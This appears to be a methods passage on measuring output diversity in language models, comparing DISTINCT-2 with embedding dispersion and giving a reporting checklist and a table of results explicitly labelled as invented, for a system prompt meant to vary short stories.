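Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary in Phi-4's conversations about 36-fold but reduced the distance between them from 0.45 to 0.02, probably because the encoder placed all the random text in roughly the same region. The embeddings revealed a problem that a word count would have hidden, because fifty answers made of different random words in every position would get the highest possible DISTINCT-2.

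Some nonsense could score well on both measures, so neither can replace reading a sample of the outputs.

### A reporting checklist

Suppose researchers test a new system prompt that should make a model's short stories more varied. Their report should first describe the comparison:

- **Baseline:** one story from each of 50 people per prompt, written under supervision, with the same request and length guidance as the model.
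- **Sample size:** 100 prompts, with 50 stories per prompt before and after the change. The researchers did not use these prompts to develop the remedy.
- **Settings:** the exact model version, temperature, top-p, chat template and both system prompts.
- **Encoder:** its name, version and input limit, with a second encoder as a check.
- **Text preparation:** the tokenizer for DISTINCT-2, the treatment of case and punctuation, and the cut to equal length, here the first 150 words of each story.
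- **Quality and ideas:** the written rules for a usable story and for what counts as one idea. The raters do not know which stories came from which source.

It should then give every result for all three sources. The numbers here are invented:

| Result, averaged over prompts | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTINCT-2 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Centroid dispersion, all stories | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
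| Centroid dispersion, usable stories | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Usable stories | 95% | 84% | 93% |
| Median length in words | 240 | 225 | 210 |
| Effective number of ideas, usable stories | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Usable stories that fit no labeled idea | 4% | 6% | 7% |

The last entry is the uncertainty, estimated by bootstrapping over the 100 prompts. The dispersion of usable stories rose by 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.08.

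Across all stories, the new prompt appears to close 60% of the gap in dispersion between the model and people. Among usable stories, it closes 40% of that gap and only 22% of the gap in the number of ideas. The researchers could fairly report that the prompt made the stories more varied and somewhat lower in quality, but not that it restored diversity to the human level.
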